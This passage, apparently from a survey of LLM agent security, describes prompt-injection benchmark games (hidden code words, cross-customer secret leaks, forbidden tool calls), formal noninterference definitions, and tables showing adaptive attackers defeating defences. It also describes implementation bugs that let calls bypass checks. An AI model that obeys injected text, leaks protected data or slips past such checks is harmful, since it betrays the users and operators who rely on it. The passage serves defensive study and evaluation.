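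A judge also reads text, so if it sees the email that misled the agent, it may be misled too. If it sees only the request and the proposed action, it may lack the facts that would justify the action. AttriGuard deliberately gave its judge very little context and found no consistent benefit from adding more.

### The three games in AgentSecBench

A low rate of successful attacks can mean that the model ignored the attacker's text or that it never saw it. *AgentSecBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, records which of these happened. It has three games:

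- **Instruction integrity.** The user asks for a one-sentence summary of a document. A footer tells the model to print a particular code word, and the attacker wins if the model does.
- **Retrieval confidentiality.** Two customers share a system. The user may see only one customer's records, but the text given to the model also contains the other's secret and an order to reveal it. The attacker wins if the secret appears in the answer.
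- **Capability integrity.** The user allows one tool. The output of a tool tells the model to select a forbidden one, and the attacker wins if the model selects it.

Each attack has a harmless counterpart, so that the test can distinguish the attacker's influence from a model's ordinary mistakes.

The games are instances of a definition that the benchmark calls intent-to-execution noninterference with permitted leakage. Let Bad be the event that the agent's output breaks the policy, and let *L*(*o*) be the information that the policy lets the agent use from an observation *o*. For any attacker's text *o* and harmless text *o*₀ with *L*(*o*) = *L*(*o*₀), the definition requires

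|Pr(Bad given *o*) − Pr(Bad given *o*₀)| ≤ ε.

A smaller ε means a more secure agent. Under strict noninterference, a summary must not change when the mail changes. Here the summary can change, as long as the probability of a violation stays almost the same.

This removes the main practical objection to noninterference, but somebody still has to write the policy. Suppose the policy in the flattering offer example lets the assistant use everything in a supplier's email. The versions with and without praise then contain different permitted information, so the definition doesn't compare them. To cover this case, the policy would have to allow the supplier's terms, exclude the praise, and count a distorted ranking as a violation.

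In the capability game, for example, the benchmark tested two models on eight attacks each. Without a defence, the forbidden action appeared in 15 of the 16 attacked runs and none of the harmless ones, so the measured difference was 15/16, or 0.938. Putting markers around the untrusted text reduced the difference to 11/16, and deleting the names of forbidden tools from the model's input reduced it to zero.

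Zero out of 16 is weak evidence on its own, because the true rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent if the runs were independent. The deletion is a better reason for confidence, because the model can't copy a name that isn't in its input and is very unlikely to invent the same arbitrary string. The markers left the name in place, so their effect depended entirely on how the model behaved. They seem to have made matters worse in the confidentiality game, where the secret appeared in 9 of 16 runs with markers and 3 of 16 without a defence.

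The benchmark combines these sources of risk in one formula. Let *q* be the chance that forbidden text gets past the filter, *p* the chance of a violation when it does, and δ the chance that the model invents the forbidden output anyway. If a final check misses a fraction *r* of violations, the risk of an executed violation is at most

*r* × (*qp* + (1 − *q*)δ).

For example, suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of forbidden text, the model follows half of what gets through, and the final check misses 10 per cent of violations. If δ is negligible, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 200.

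The experiment is too small to rank defences. Its two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, are far smaller than those companies use for serious work. No attack succeeded in the instruction game even without a defence, so the game couldn't show whether any defence helped. Scoring by exact strings also misses secrets that a model reveals in other words. The distinction between removing text and warning the model about it doesn't depend on model size.

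### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attack with fixed wording tests a defence against someone who doesn't know the defence is there. Yu He's team also used 61 cases from AgentDojo to test an automated attacker that had information about how each defence worked and which calls it blocked, and could revise its text up to 200 times.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
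|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PIGuard | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PromptArmor | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MetaSecAlign | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 0.0% | 9.8% |

(PIGuard is a trained detector of injected text, and MetaSecAlign trains the model itself to resist injection.)

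On the fixed attacks, MELON and AttriGuard looked equally good with Gemini. Against the adaptive attacker, MELON failed in 50 of the 61 cases and AttriGuard in 4. Raising the attacker's limit to 500 attempts increased MELON's failure rate to 90 per cent and left AttriGuard's unchanged.

The test is convincing evidence that a score of zero against fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence for AttriGuard's lead, because the team that built AttriGuard also ran the attacks and used a stricter AttriGuard setting than in the main experiments. With only 61 cases, AttriGuard's true failure rate with Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 per cent. The comparison also leaves out CaMeL, which had stopped every fixed attack.

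Willison reported 720 failed injection attempts on recent Anthropic models, which suggests that newer models resist injection much better than the ones in this test. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, and a more persistent or inventive attacker might succeed more often.

### What researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues reviewed 11 security benchmarks and 22 studies that attacked agents and published at least some of their materials. Ten of the benchmarks came from those studies.

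Prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools were the best-covered threats. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks. Few studies examined attacks that persist across sessions, or attacks on the people who supervise agents. Only seven studies evaluated a defence. Because Baek and colleagues excluded studies without public materials, these gaps may be smaller in the field as a whole.

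Benchmarks usually reset an agent's memory between tasks, so they can easily miss attacks that persist from one task to the next. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of an agent that sees an administrator's password while debugging a database and uses it four days later for an unrelated job. Most benchmarks also don't specify who may give the agent orders or where data may go, so they can't test a goal that depends on those facts.

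Scores are hard to compare because researchers count different events as successful attacks. Baek and colleagues propose separating three levels: the attacker changes the model's response, changes what the agent decides to do, or causes a real change in an outside system. AgentSecBench runs no tools and counts an attack as successful if a forbidden string appears in the model's output. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker achieved a goal in a simulated environment. Ali and colleagues count an attack as blocked if their gateway refuses one of the calls on a prepared list. The 11 per cent failure rate for their gateway and the 7 per cent rate for AttriGuard therefore don't show which is safer.

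Results from the same benchmark can cover different numbers of cases. For AgentDojo, Baek and colleagues list 629 attack cases, Yu He's team started from 944 and used 882, and Ali and colleagues started from 949 and could judge 588. It can also be unclear whether the user's task succeeded. In 18 of the 420 complete runs by Ahad and colleagues, the benchmark's result for the task did not match whether the action the user had authorised took place.

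To make results comparable, Baek and colleagues want researchers to report the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, the agent's permissions and initial memory, and the versions of its model and tools. They also want tests to measure delays, false alarms and lost work, since a defence can block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything.

### Guarantees and detection rates

A guarantee by construction covers every input, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, if ordinary code blocks every message to an address outside an approved list, no wording in an email can change that. A detection rate is an estimate from a sample, and it may change with the model, the task or the attacker's patience. Each proposed goal includes some requirements that can be guaranteed by construction and others for which only a detection rate can be estimated.

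| Goal | What code can guarantee | What tests can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad integrity | Text labelled untrusted can't choose a protected action or recipient | Whether the model interprets what it reads correctly |
| Contextual security, in its four-condition form | Data isolation, and source authorization where labels and written permissions exist | Task alignment, action alignment and how much the user meant to delegate |
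| Intent-to-execution integrity | Instruction and data-flow integrity within a written policy, and limits on what a tool can reach | Judgment integrity, and whether a tool misuses the access it has |
| Intent Preservation | Fixed limits on tools, recipients and data | Whether a request fits the agent's purpose |
| Limited authority | Every action stays within the permitted set | Whether a permitted action does harm |

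The guarantees depend on every action passing through the check, and engineers have to verify that it does. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, blocking one call could cause the software to skip the next check. This let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run unchecked, and two of them carried out the unauthorised action. The prototype by Ali and colleagues verified signatures but kept no record of used requests, so it would have accepted an exact copy of an old request. These are ordinary software bugs that engineers can fix once they find them.

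That fix doesn't work for the flattering offer, because the assistant's ranking isn't a call that code can allow or refuse. The company could instead have the assistant rank the suppliers twice, once from their emails and once from a plain list of prices and terms. If the rankings differed, an employee would have reason to look more closely, though the cause might be that the list left out something relevant.
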